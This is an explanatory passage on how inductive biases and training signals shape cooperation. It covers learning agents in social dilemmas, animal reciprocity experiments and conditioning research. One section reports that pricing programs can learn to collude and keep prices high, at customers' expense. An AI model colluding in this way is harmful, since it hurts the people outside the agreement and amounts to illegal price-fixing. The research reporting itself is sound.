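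Finally, two extorters trained against each other. Each still adapted to its partner, so pressure from one pushed the other to cooperate more within a game. Parameter updates reinforced this from one game to the next, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation. With A2C this last stage was unstable, and some of the five repetitions fell back into defection.

In the full experiment, all these stages happen at once. The random memory-one players keep every agent adaptive, because no fixed strategy does well against all of them. Being adaptive makes the agents worth extorting, and when they try to extort each other, they end up cooperating. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate strategy for that case, so it doesn't need to adapt and its partner can't influence how it plays.

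These agents probably did not simply learn Pavlov. With these payoffs, defecting on a Pavlov player gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in the next round, so Pavlov deters defection only if later points count as much as immediate ones. Their cooperation also has a different source from the Q-learners'. Weis and colleagues kept the payoffs and network size fixed and changed the partners, which are part of the training signal.

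### Building in a concern for others

Researchers have also changed the rewards themselves. The social preference that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents comes from a 1999 model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of *N* players with earnings *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, player *i* receives

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0),

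where each sum runs over the other players. (This α has nothing to do with the step size above.) The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, and the β term is a penalty for earning more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call them envy and guilt.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 points to the other's 0, so the formula gives the defector 4 − 4β. This is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation if β is above one quarter, so enough guilt removes greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator. But the exploited player now receives −4α, which is no better than the original 0 and usually worse, so neither penalty removes the fear of being exploited. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however large the two penalties are.

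In Harvest and Cleanup, the two orchard games, players earn points at different times, so the agents compared running totals in which each reward counted for less over time. They could also fine each other, which took 1 point from the agent that imposed the fine and 50 from the one that received it.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where somebody has to leave the apples and clear the waste. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned, and the group earned far more than selfish agents did. Envy did not help there, because a fine can discourage an agent from picking apples but does not make cleaning more attractive.

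In Harvest, where the problem is overpicking, envy worked much better than guilt. A single envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard going, because it fined agents that picked too much. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained.

Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties to test whether their timing mattered. When delayed, the guilt penalty no longer helped in Cleanup, nor did the envy penalty in Harvest.

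The researchers acknowledge that the guilty agents were "quite exploitable". Guilt holds an agent back when it is ahead but gives it no way to respond when others take advantage of it, whereas Pavlov and tit-for-tat players defect after being exploited. Cooperation in Cleanup therefore needed a group made up largely of guilty agents.

### Letting selection choose the preference

Hughes and colleagues chose their formula and searched for good values of α and β. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, asked whether selection could find a suitable preference without a preset formula. They kept the two orchard games and gave each agent a second, very small neural network that computed an extra reward from the recent earnings of all five players. During its lifetime, each agent learnt how to act from apples plus this extra reward, while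 selection and mutation changed the reward network over a longer period.

When each agent had its own reward network and met partners at random, selection mostly favoured selfish networks. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents with no reward network, whose total earnings settled at about zero. They did only moderately better in Harvest. As is familiar from evolutionary theory, an agent whose reward network makes it clean up waste earns fewer points than a partner whose network does not, so the selfish network is copied more often.

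Two changes solved the problem. One was to rank agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved and put similar agents in the same game, so that cooperators mostly met cooperators. This worked only when the agents also had reward networks. The other was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select these networks by the whole group's earnings, while still selecting the rest of each agent by its own earnings. These groups did about as well with random matching as the inequity-averse agents, which used a hand-made formula.

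Different networks evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough to have a simple network that in effect rewarded an agent when others earned something. The Harvest network had two large components with opposing effects, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra complexity helped to restrain overpicking. No single amount of concern for others suited both games. All the agents could also see exactly what the others had earned, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

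Selection produced these preferences only when the researchers either sorted agents by measured cooperativeness or scored reward networks by what the group earned. When they scored everything by individual success and matched agents at random, little cooperation evolved.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which inequity-averse agents fail to cooperate, and reports that the method needs precise tuning. One possible reason, given the arithmetic above, is that settings that work in one game can fail in another. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results in the orchard games with α at 5 and β at 0.05, but in the common prisoner's dilemma β has to be above 0.25 before guilt outweighs the gain from exploiting a cooperator. In Altmann and colleagues' example, the threshold is one third.

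In a method called LIO, agents learn how much to reward each other for good behaviour. LIO agents cooperated with the original payoffs but did worse when every payoff was multiplied by the same number, even though this leaves the dilemma unchanged. The rewards they had learnt to give were the right size only for the original scale.

Their own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences in reward instead. If you take 4 points from a cooperator who got 0 and usually gets 0, your program reports the 4, the other program replies with the difference of −4, and both of you adjust your rewards by it. You now learn from a reward of 0, and your victim learns from a reward of 4. This swaps the payoffs of exploiting and being exploited, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The adjustment is a difference between actual payoffs, so it scales with them. Altmann and colleagues prove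 that it favours mutual cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, though they do not claim that learning will always reach it. The scheme also relies on agents to report what they earned, so a defector that didn't report would keep its 4 points.

### Whether a new reward counts as a bias

Hughes and colleagues describe social preferences as inductive biases, and Wang and colleagues use the same term for evolved ones. An obvious objection is that an inductive bias favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, whereas a social preference changes the reward, and so changes which solutions fit. If you reward an agent for caring about its neighbours and it then looks after them, you have changed its objective and learnt nothing about how it generalises.

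One of the experiments by Hughes and colleagues supports the objection. They built a game with two players in separate rooms, where one player had all the apples and could press a button to send the uneaten ones to the other. Pressing it could only lower that player's score. Selfish agents never pressed the button, but guilty agents did. An agent whose only objective was to get apples for itself would not press it, however skilled or farsighted it was, so the guilty agents must have had a different objective.

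However, delaying the penalties removed the benefit of the social preference. Apart from a small effect of discounting, a late penalty makes much the same behaviour worthwhile as an immediate one. If the preference worked only by changing which behaviour was worthwhile, the delay should have made little difference. So the preference was also helping the agents learn.

The answer also depends on which process we regard as the learner. Wang and colleagues selected reward networks by how many apples the agents collected, not by the extra reward the networks produced. If we regard selection as the learner, a reward network was part of the agent's design, much like its architecture, and made some behaviour easier to learn, but for an agent learning within its lifetime, the network was part of the reward.

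It seems best to count social preferences as training signal when asking why a particular agent cooperates, though they work partly by making learning easier. On that view, the orchard experiments show that selfish rewards were a bottleneck. Agents of the same design did much better for the group once the rewards changed, so they already had the capacity to do so. The Q-learners provide much clearer evidence about inductive bias, because their starting values alone can determine whether they learn to defect or to play Pavlov.

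### When cooperation harms customers

All these experiments count a result as cooperative if it is good for the players. Suppose two shops sell the same product. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The payoffs can be exactly those of the prisoner's dilemma, and two programs that learn Pavlov will keep prices high and punish any cut with a round of low prices. Customers pay more as a result, but the payoff table does not include them.

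Bertrand and colleagues point out that economists and machine-learning researchers have studied this behaviour almost independently. Machine-learning researchers consider it a success, while economists consider it collusion, which is illegal between sellers.

Bertrand and colleagues cite a finding that a third of Amazon's largest independent sellers used pricing programs by 2015. They also describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein, in which Q-learning programs kept prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts.

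The evidence from real markets is less direct. Assad and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competing stations had adopted it. We would expect this if the programs had learnt to collude, but not if the software merely helped each station judge demand, since a single adopter should then have gained too. But we can't tell from margins what strategy a program was using.

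The strategy matters because learners without memory can also keep prices high, without any threat of retaliation. Bertrand and colleagues regard cooperation backed by retaliation as stronger, since neither side gains by breaking it. Their results suggest that such collusion can arise without any instruction to collude, from ordinary learning with a small step size, few random moves and starting estimates that happen to be high.

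A social preference that covered only the other players would not protect customers either. A pricing program with a large enough penalty for earning more than its rival would tend to avoid undercutting it, even though customers would benefit from the lower price.

The theorem does not extend to pricing, where sellers have many possible prices and demand changes, and Bertrand and colleagues leave price competition to future work. Their result also does not show how often learners in general will cooperate, because it assumes conditions chosen to make cooperation possible.

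Weis and colleagues extrapolate more boldly, suggesting that ordinary reinforcement learning with diverse partners could produce cooperation at scale because large language models already adapt in context and train on very varied material. Their evidence comes from networks with 128 hidden units playing one game with two possible moves. The mechanism they describe also depends on agents not being told whom they face, but deployed systems will often know who their partners are.

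## What stops animals from cooperating

Animals that live in groups usually know their partners and may meet them for years, which ought to favour reciprocity. Vampire bats are a well-known example. A bat dies if it goes more than 60 hours without blood, but one that has fed can regurgitate part of its meal for a hungry neighbour. In an experiment published in 1984, Gerald Wilkinson kept one bat at a time away from food while the rest of a captive group fed, then returned it. The fed bats gave blood to bats that had given blood to them before.

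Stevens and Hauser, in *Cooperative brains*, doubt even this case. They point out that the experiment involved only eight bats, and that most donations in the wild went to the donor's infant or other relatives. Bats that habitually feed relatives could also feed unrelated bats without keeping track of favours.

In *Why be nice?* (2004), Stevens and Hauser argue that reciprocity between unrelated animals is rare, and possibly absent outside humans, because it is mentally demanding. An animal that helps another has to wait for the favour to be returned, and when its own turn to give comes, it has to resist keeping everything. It also has to remember what each partner did, which gets harder with more partners, and judge whether it received about as much as it gave. Rats trained to press a key four times usually get the number right, but when the target is 24 they often press anywhere between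 20 and 30 times. An animal that counts this roughly could repay one banana with one banana, but it might not notice if a partner returned slightly less of a larger amount.

This explanation is largely about capacity. Tit-for-tat needs only two internal states, but that count assumes a single opponent and a perfect record of its last move. An animal has to recognise its partner and remember that partner's last move, perhaps for days and after dealing with several others. If it can't, changing its rewards will not make it play tit-for-tat. Impatience fits this explanation less well, because an animal that prefers to eat now may still be able to wait.

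### Blue jays and delayed food

Clements and Stephens tested captive blue jays in 1995. As Stevens and Hauser describe the experiment, two birds sat in neighbouring boxes and each pecked one of two keys, to cooperate or to defect. Each bird received 3 food pellets if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got none. The jays soon defected. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave each bird the most food, the jays cooperated for many days, so they could evidently work the keys and respond to the payoffs.

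Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) asked whether impatience explained the defection in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They built two V-shaped compartments side by side, each with one perch at the back and two at the front. A bird cooperated by hopping from the back to the inner front perch and defected by hopping to the outer one. The birds could see each other only after they had chosen. In each of eight pairs, one bird chose freely and the other was a stooge, trained to hop to whichever perch a computer lit. This let the researchers make the stooge play tit-for-tat or defect every time.

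The free bird received 4 pellets for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 6 for defecting on a cooperator and none for cooperating with a defector. Suppose the stooge plays tit-for-tat and both birds have just cooperated. If the free bird defects once and then cooperates again, it gets 6 pellets now and none on the next play. If it cooperates both times, it gets 4 each time. Cooperating is better only if a pellet on the next play is worth more than half as much to the bird as a pellet now.

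Stevens and Hauser give a standard formula for this loss of value. A reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*), where a larger *k* means less patience. Plays in the jay experiment were five seconds apart. Experiments with pigeons put *k* at 0.67 per second, so food five seconds away is worth only 23% of food now, and a pigeon would do better by defecting. For rats *k* is 0.17, which makes the later food worth 54%, just enough to favour cooperation. (In a similar experiment with money, people discounted a reward by half when it was about six years away.) Nobody had estimated *k* for jays, but these figures show how a delay of a few seconds could affect whether an animal cooperates.

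To reduce the effect of impatience, the researchers held the food back in one treatment and gave it to the bird after every play in the other. When they held it back, pellets dropped into a transparent box where the bird could see them, and a flap released them after every fourth play. The four plays came in quick succession, with nearly six minutes between groups. Four rounds of cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner produced one meal of 16 pellets, while four rounds of defection produced 12.

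Before each test, the researchers used payoffs that favoured cooperation until the jay cooperated at least 80% of the time on two consecutive days. They then switched to the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 free choices. The experiment therefore tested whether cooperation would last once begun, not whether jays would discover it unaided.

Cooperation fell towards zero against a stooge that always defected, whether or not the food was held back. Against tit-for-tat, it stayed high when the food was held back but declined when the food came at once, although three of the eight birds kept cooperating even then. The table below gives the chance that a free bird cooperated after each outcome against tit-for-tat, with two theoretical strategies for comparison.

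| Previous play | Food held back | Food at once | Tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 76% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Jay defected, stooge cooperated | 64% | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| Jay cooperated, stooge defected | 59% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Both defected | 39% | 23% | 0% | 100% |

A bird that followed these averages for a long time would cooperate on about 64% of plays when the food was held back and about 41% when it was not. Most of the difference comes from how readily the jays cooperated again after defecting.

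The jays still cooperated about half the time after being exploited, so they were not playing tit-for-tat themselves. They had no need to retaliate, because their partner never defected first. The experiment shows that jays can cooperate with a reciprocating partner, which is easier than stopping a bird that chooses freely from defecting.

Stevens and Stephens (2004), in *The economic basis of cooperation*, let both birds choose freely and delivered their food immediately. Four pairs played a prisoner's dilemma with similar payoffs. By the last third of the trials, both birds cooperated on only 5% of plays, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. In another game, a bird's choice determined only whether its partner was fed, so cooperating didn't reduce its own food. Mutual cooperation in that game ended at 54%, but some of this may have been habit, because the researchers had also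 trained the pairs to cooperate beforehand.

### Whether impatience is a limit or a bias

A lack of capacity can't explain the result with the stooges, because the same jays cooperated in one treatment and defected in the other. The researchers changed the timing of the reward, which is part of the training signal. But the timing mattered only because jays strongly prefer immediate food, a preference they had before the experiment.

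Discounting future rewards is closer to an inductive bias than to a limit on what an animal can do, since a patient species and an impatient one could have identical experiences and learn different behaviour. It is not a bias in the strictest sense, because an animal that discounts steeply has not overlooked an equally good alternative. For a bird that values the next meal at a quarter of this one, defecting is the better choice.

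In autumn, wild jays stop eating every acorn they find and start hiding some for later, which Stevens and Hauser cite as evidence that how much an animal discounts future rewards depends on context. Still, hoarding may be a specialised habit that doesn't help a jay wait in other situations. In *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, Stevens and Duque (2016) add that impatience can be sensible, because a partner may die or forget the favour before repaying it.

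Holding the food back made defection less tempting, but it also combined the gain from defecting and the loss from the stooge's retaliation in one meal. That could help a jay that was patient enough but had trouble connecting a choice with its later consequences. In a preliminary experiment without partners, Stephens and colleagues found that holding food back made six jays choose larger, later rewards more often, provided the trials came in quick groups. So the treatment did affect patience, though it may also have helped learning.

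Bautista and Martín found that coal tits also failed to cooperate, even in easier conditions where each bird played a weakened prisoner's dilemma against itself. The birds may have been impatient, or may not have learnt how one choice affected the next payoff, but fear of a selfish partner can't explain the result.

### Rats that return favours

Norway rats provide the best evidence that limited memory does not rule out reciprocity. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) trained female rats to pull a stick that delivered food to a partner. The rats pulled more often for an unfamiliar partner if other rats had recently helped them. This behaviour, called generalised reciprocity, requires very little memory because the rat only has to register whether another rat helped it.

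Direct reciprocity requires more, because the animal has to treat each partner according to what that partner did. In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* (Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky, 2021), each rat met four partners on four consecutive days. Some partners provided food and others did not. On the fifth day, the rat met one of them again and could now feed it. The rat gave about as much help as that partner had given, even though it had dealt with several rats in the meantime. Stevens and Hauser thought this kind of record-keeping would be too difficult, though a wild rat may meet more than four partners.

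The result is also hard to reconcile with the argument about patience. By the formula above, a rat would value food a day from now at almost nothing, yet rats repay help days after receiving it. They could do so by following a rule such as "help those who helped you". Such a rule depends on past help, so the rat doesn't need to foresee a return or wait for one. Natural selection may have favoured the rule for its long-run benefits, in which case rats would inherit it as a bias.

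When Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012) made food harder to pull in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor*, rats reduced their help to unhelpful partners more than their help to cooperative ones. The rats' cost was the effort of pulling a stick, whereas a cooperating jay gave up two pellets on every play. The payoffs may therefore explain part of the contrast between the species.

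The training also complicates the results, because teaching the rats to pull may have encouraged them to reciprocate. Schweinfurth (2020), in *The social life of Norway rats*, acknowledges criticism of the training and the artificial set-up, but cites two studies in which rats returned grooming without being trained to. The review also reports that female rats follow the generalised rule but males do not. Lack of memory is unlikely to explain that difference if males can remember partners well enough for direct reciprocity.

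Wild birds have also repaid help. Stevens and Duque describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues with pied flycatchers, small birds that join their neighbours in driving owls away from nests. One neighbouring pair helped the tested pair, and another did not. About an hour later, owls appeared at both neighbours' nests. Of the 32 pairs tested, 30 went to the nest of the pair that had helped, 2 stayed at home, and none went to the other nest.

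In *The reciprocity controversy*, Carter (2014) argues that reciprocity seems rare in animals mainly because researchers narrowed its meaning to versions of tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Carter considers the original, broader concept well supported. Stevens and Duque have moved partway toward this view, accepting that different forms of reciprocity require different abilities and that an animal can respond to a general liking for its partner instead of tracking favours precisely. They also cite experiments in which people often forgot their partners' latest moves, and simulations in which tit-for-tat had difficulty evolving at the same error rates. An animal's difficulty with tit-for-tat is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the capacity for reciprocity in general.

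### Chimpanzees and intolerant partners

Chimpanzees often understand a cooperative task but fail at it because of their partner. In *Engineering cooperation in chimpanzees*, Melis, Hare and Tomasello (2006) gave pairs a task in which both chimpanzees had to pull ropes at the same time to bring food within reach. Pairs that shared food outside the experiment tended to succeed, while pairs that didn't share rarely cooperated. Chimpanzees that had already succeeded stopped cooperating when the researchers gave them a less tolerant partner.

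Those chimpanzees behaved differently with different partners, but they had not lost the skill. It is harder to tell whether bias or signal explains the change. If a dominant animal takes all the food, its partner gets nothing for pulling and has good reason to stop. The partner's problem is the reward, but the dominant animal's temperament determines that reward, so temperament is the problem for the pair as a whole. The experiment varied tolerance by changing partners, which changed the temperament and the reward together.

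In *Tolerance allows bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task*, Hare, Melis and colleagues (2007) compared two predictions about which species would cooperate better. Chimpanzees hunt together in the wild, which might make them better at joint tasks. But bonobos seemed more tolerant, and work on domesticated animals, including foxes bred for tameness, suggested that a calmer temperament could improve social problem-solving. The two species cooperated equally well when the food was spread out, but bonobos did better when one animal could easily monopolise it. Bonobos were also more willing to feed side by side, and Hare and colleagues concluded that tolerance explained their success.

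A later replication supports the difference in behaviour, but not the explanation that bonobos cooperate more because they are more tolerant. Nolte, Sterck and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, tested both species at one facility, with food either at the two ends of a platform or in the middle. Bonobos again cooperated more than chimpanzees when one animal could monopolise the food, but the two species were about equally willing to feed together. Either bonobos have some other advantage, or feeding side by side is a poor measure of the tolerance that matters when animals work for food. Groups within each species may also differ too much for those at one facility to represent the whole species.

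The amount of food can affect whether the same animals cooperate. *Cooperating elephants mitigate competition until the stakes get too high* describes semi-wild Asian elephants that pulled together successfully in about 81% of cases over 45 sessions. When the researchers limited the food, the elephants fought and monopolised it more often, and cooperation quickly broke down. The elephants had the skill throughout, so the change in reward fairly clearly caused the breakdown.

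Chimpanzees can also keep competition under control. In *Ape duos and trios* (2014), Suchak, Eppley and colleagues gave a group of 11 chimpanzees free access to an apparatus that took two or three of them to operate. The chimpanzees chose their own partners and, without training, succeeded 3,565 times. In *How chimpanzees cooperate in a competitive world* (2016), by Suchak and colleagues, some chimpanzees tried to freeload or drive others away. The chimpanzees avoided competitive partners and sometimes punished them. They cooperated five times as often as they competed, according to Emory University's *Chimpanzees choose cooperation over competition* (2016).

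Schmidt and Tomasello replied in *How chimpanzees cooperate* that the apparatus had removed the usual obstacles to cooperation. The experimenters had already divided the food, so a dominant animal could not easily take it all, and no chimpanzee could get food alone. Schmidt and Tomasello added that more than half of the attempts to take undeserved food succeeded, and that the experimenters hadn't shown that punishment made freeloaders behave better later.

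The two sides agree that chimpanzees can work together. If Schmidt and Tomasello are right about the apparatus, it changed the signal by protecting each animal's share. Being able to choose partners may also have helped, but we can't tell how much without a comparison in which the chimpanzees could not choose. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads* notes that a newly formed group of 15 chimpanzees had a high success rate on Suchak's task, but a lower one than the established group. Familiarity may help, but the groups also differed in other ways.

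More tolerance isn't always better for a group. *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Koomen and Herrmann that chimpanzees preserved a shared resource better when they were less tolerant and further apart in rank. This may be because a dominant animal keeps others from using it up.

### Why wolves outperformed dogs

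If breeding for tameness had made dogs more cooperative in general, they should work together better than wolves. Marshall-Pescini, Schwarz and colleagues tested this in *Importance of a species’ socioecology* (2017) with wolves and dogs raised in similar conditions and living in packs. Two animals each had to pull one end of a rope at the same time to bring in a tray of food. If only one pulled, the rope came loose. Before any training in the joint task, five of seven wolf pairs succeeded at least once, compared with one of eight dog pairs.

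The dogs were as interested in the apparatus as the wolves, but they tended to pull at different moments, so they usually failed to get the food. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues think each dog held back to avoid a conflict over the rope. Wolves were more willing to pull side by side, and once they began cooperating, they quickly learnt to coordinate in harder versions of the task.

Dogs do not seem to lack the skill to cooperate. *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task* reports a version of the task in which the animal reached the rope before its human partner and had to wait. Both species waited successfully in 88% of trials. This test is demanding, and rooks have failed a similar one with partners of their own species. However, the human partners knew what to do, which might have made coordination easier. *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs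 be as successful as wolves* (2018) tested this possibility by pairing dogs with a dog that had already learnt the task, and the dogs still did worse than wolves.

Dogs can also help each other when they don't have to share a rope. In *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity*, dogs in separate kennels pulled food towards their neighbours, and did so more often for dogs that had helped them. A gap between the kennels prevented physical contact, which would have removed most of the risk of a fight. This fits the idea that dogs avoid conflict over the apparatus, but the task was also easier because only one dog had to pull.

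Dogs' capacity looks sufficient and both species were working for the same kind of food, so the best explanation is a bias in how dogs behave around other dogs. Similar rearing makes an inherited difference more likely, but fifteen pairs from one research centre can't show how widely it holds. Experience also matters, and pack dogs may have had fewer chances to learn that pulling beside another dog is safe. The University of Veterinary Medicine, Vienna, where the researchers worked, notes that pet dogs can cooperate well and suggests that owners with several dogs train them to tolerate each other.

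*Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* offers another account of domestication, the Canine Cooperation Hypothesis. Wolves already raise young, hunt and defend territory together, so dogs could have inherited the basis for working with people instead of acquiring it during domestication. On this account, breeding may have changed how dogs behave towards people without making them better at cooperating with other dogs.

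## What conditioning failed to teach animals, and what breeding changed

The researchers who tested jays and rats for cooperation first had to teach them to hop to a perch or pull a stick. They did this by conditioning, changing an animal's behaviour within its lifetime by rewards, punishments or paired events. Psychologists divide conditioning into two kinds. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, one event regularly comes before another and the animal learns to expect the second. A dog that hears a bell before every meal begins to salivate at the bell. In operant conditioning, the animal's own action brings the reward or punishment, and rewarded actions become more frequent.

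For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that both kinds of conditioning worked the same way for any species, signal or action. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls this general-process learning theory. It implied that researchers could discover the laws of learning from any convenient case, such as a rat pressing a lever. A Macmillan psychology textbook quotes Gregory Kimble, who claimed in 1956 that almost anything an animal can do can be conditioned to any stimulus it can perceive.

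Taken literally, that means an animal's capacity is the only limit on what it can be taught. If an animal can make a movement and notice a signal, a trainer with suitable rewards should be able to connect the two.

### Animals that stopped doing what they had learnt

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, ran a company that trained animals for fairs, museums, shops and television. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes some of the cases in which the conditioning went wrong.

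The Brelands taught a raccoon to pick up a coin for food, which was easy. Then they required it to drop the coin into a metal box. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When it had to deliver two coins for each reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, but it got worse, and the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

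Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They learnt quickly and worked eagerly for some weeks or months. Then one pig after another began to drop the coins on the way, root at them with its snout and toss them in the air. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them hungrier strengthened the habit. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day.

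Some chickens failed in a similar way. Their task was to peck plastic capsules off the end of a slide, and they did this reliably while the experimenter placed the capsules by hand. Once the capsules came rolling down the slide, about a fifth of the chickens began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift, in which an animal's species-typical behaviour displaces a rewarded one. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may help remove a crayfish's shell. Pigs root for theirs, and chickens hammer seed pods and insects. The Brelands concluded that conditioning theorists had been wrong to treat animals as blank slates, ignore the differences between species, and assume that all responses are about equally easy to condition to all stimuli.

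The pigs and chickens had already done the task well, so lack of capacity can't explain these failures. The new behaviour also gave the animals no benefit, since it took more effort and delayed the food. The Brelands thought the animals had brought a bias with them that continued training did not overcome.

The Brelands' evidence is a set of cases they chose from a larger number of failures, not an experiment with comparison groups. Most chickens mastered the capsule task, and most of the company's exhibits evidently worked. Some of those successes may also have depended on instinct. The University of Central Arkansas's *Evolutionary Influences* notes that the acts were seldom new to the animals. For example, a duck that appears to play the guitar is dabbling at the strings.

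### Why rats blame a taste for illness

John Garcia found a more precise bias while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste and that the rats had linked this taste with the effects of the radiation.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats link some events more readily than others. Each lick at a drinking spout delivered sweetened water and set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some rats ill, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a foot shock. After several pairings, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

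| What followed drinking | Later avoidance of the taste | Later avoidance of the light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Strong | Weak |
| Shock | Weak | Strong |

This is inductive bias in the strict sense. The taste, the light and the noise had all come before the illness equally often, so the rats had as much reason to blame the light as the taste. They mostly learnt to avoid the taste, while rats that were shocked instead mostly learnt to avoid the light and noise.

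The crossover between illness and shock matters because it rules out simpler explanations. A standard model of classical conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, shows why. Let *V* be the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome. After each pairing, it changes by

change in *V* = *c* × *o* × (*L* − total *V*).

Here *c* depends on how noticeable the cue is, *o* depends on the outcome, and *L* is the most that the outcome can support. The total covers all the cues present, so cues that appear together share the same error. If the taste gains more than the light when illness follows, the taste must have the larger *c*. But then the taste should also gain more when shock follows, and in the rats the light gained more. No set of fixed values for *c* and *o* fits both results, so the model needs a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome.

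Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers thought the experiment had too many treatments and others thought it had too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Rats that were shocked learned to avoid pellets by their size, while rats that were made ill learned to avoid them by their taste.

Neither experiment had control groups. Domjan explains that illness could therefore have made the rats wary of any new taste for a while, and shock could have made them wary of new sights and sounds, without the rats having associated anything. Domjan and Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist, but the effect of shock wore off within five minutes and that of illness within six hours.

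Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results such effects could not explain. Rats licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and then received a shock, an injection that made them ill, or a harmless injection. Each rat experienced only one such pairing. The next day, the rats that had been shocked received the illness-inducing injection, and those that had been ill received a shock. All of these rats had now experienced both, and differed only in which one had followed the cue. In a test four days later, rats almost entirely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of learning when the light had come before illness or the taste before shock.

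Adult rats might have learned the bias from experience, since bad food usually has a taste and a blow usually does not. So Domjan and his colleagues tested one-day-old rats. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used a smooth cardboard surface instead of light and noise. Illness turned the pups against a taste but not against the cardboard, and shock did the opposite. Pups that young have had very little chance to learn what causes illness, so inheritance is a better explanation than learning.

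The bias doesn't make the other associations impossible, since rats have learned under different conditions to avoid a taste paired with shock. Domjan also estimates that fewer than a dozen published experiments include all four combinations, even though introductory textbooks routinely report the result.

### Preparedness, and when slow learning looks like inability

Martin Seligman proposed in 1970 that associations lie along a scale of preparedness. In Seligman's (1980) summary, evolution has prepared organisms to associate certain events, left them unprepared for others, and made them contraprepared for others still. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* explains the scale by how much training an association needs. An animal may learn a prepared association in a single trial but needs repeated pairings to learn an unprepared one. A contraprepared association runs against the animal's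 inherited tendencies.

Suppose that in the model above there is only one cue, and each pairing closes a fixed share *k* of the gap between the association's present strength and its maximum. After *n* pairings, the association has reached 1 − (1 − *k*)^*n* of its full strength. It reaches 90% after one pairing if *k* is 0.9, after 45 if *k* is 0.05, and after about 2,300 if *k* is 0.001. The animal can form the association fully in all three cases, but an experimenter who stopped after 100 pairings at the lowest rate would see less than a tenth of the full strength, and might easily conclude that the animal could not learn the association.

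Calling an association prepared because animals learn it quickly doesn't explain why they learn it quickly. That explanation needs independent evidence of preparedness, such as tests on newborn animals or knowledge of what a species eats. Rozin and Kalat (1971) used the second kind of evidence to argue that rats learn about food very differently from how they learn in standard laboratory tasks, in ways that make sense as evolutionary adaptations. A rat samples many foods and may not feel ill until hours after eating a harmful one, and adult rats can learn to avoid a taste even when illness follows it by several hours.

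Seligman thought his paper had little effect in its first decade. He wrote that researchers often cited it, but mostly to pay lip service to evolution while working as they always had.

### Whether instinctive drift is itself conditioning

The Brelands called their failures a "clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", which many behaviourists took as a betrayal. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner at first thought the couple were abandoning the field.

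But conditioning theory has its own explanation. The Brelands were thinking of operant conditioning, in which the pig learns that delivering a coin brings food. The same procedure also allows classical conditioning, because food arrives soon after each successful handling of a coin. The coin becomes a signal for food, and the pig begins to treat it like food. The more often the pig succeeds, the stronger this association becomes.

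This would explain why the drift began only after a period of success, since the animals needed time to learn that the coin signalled food. It would also explain why hunger made the drift worse, since hunger strengthens responses to food. The chickens' behavior fits this explanation because they were already knocking capsules off the slide for food when they started pounding them, although the movement of the capsules may also have mattered.

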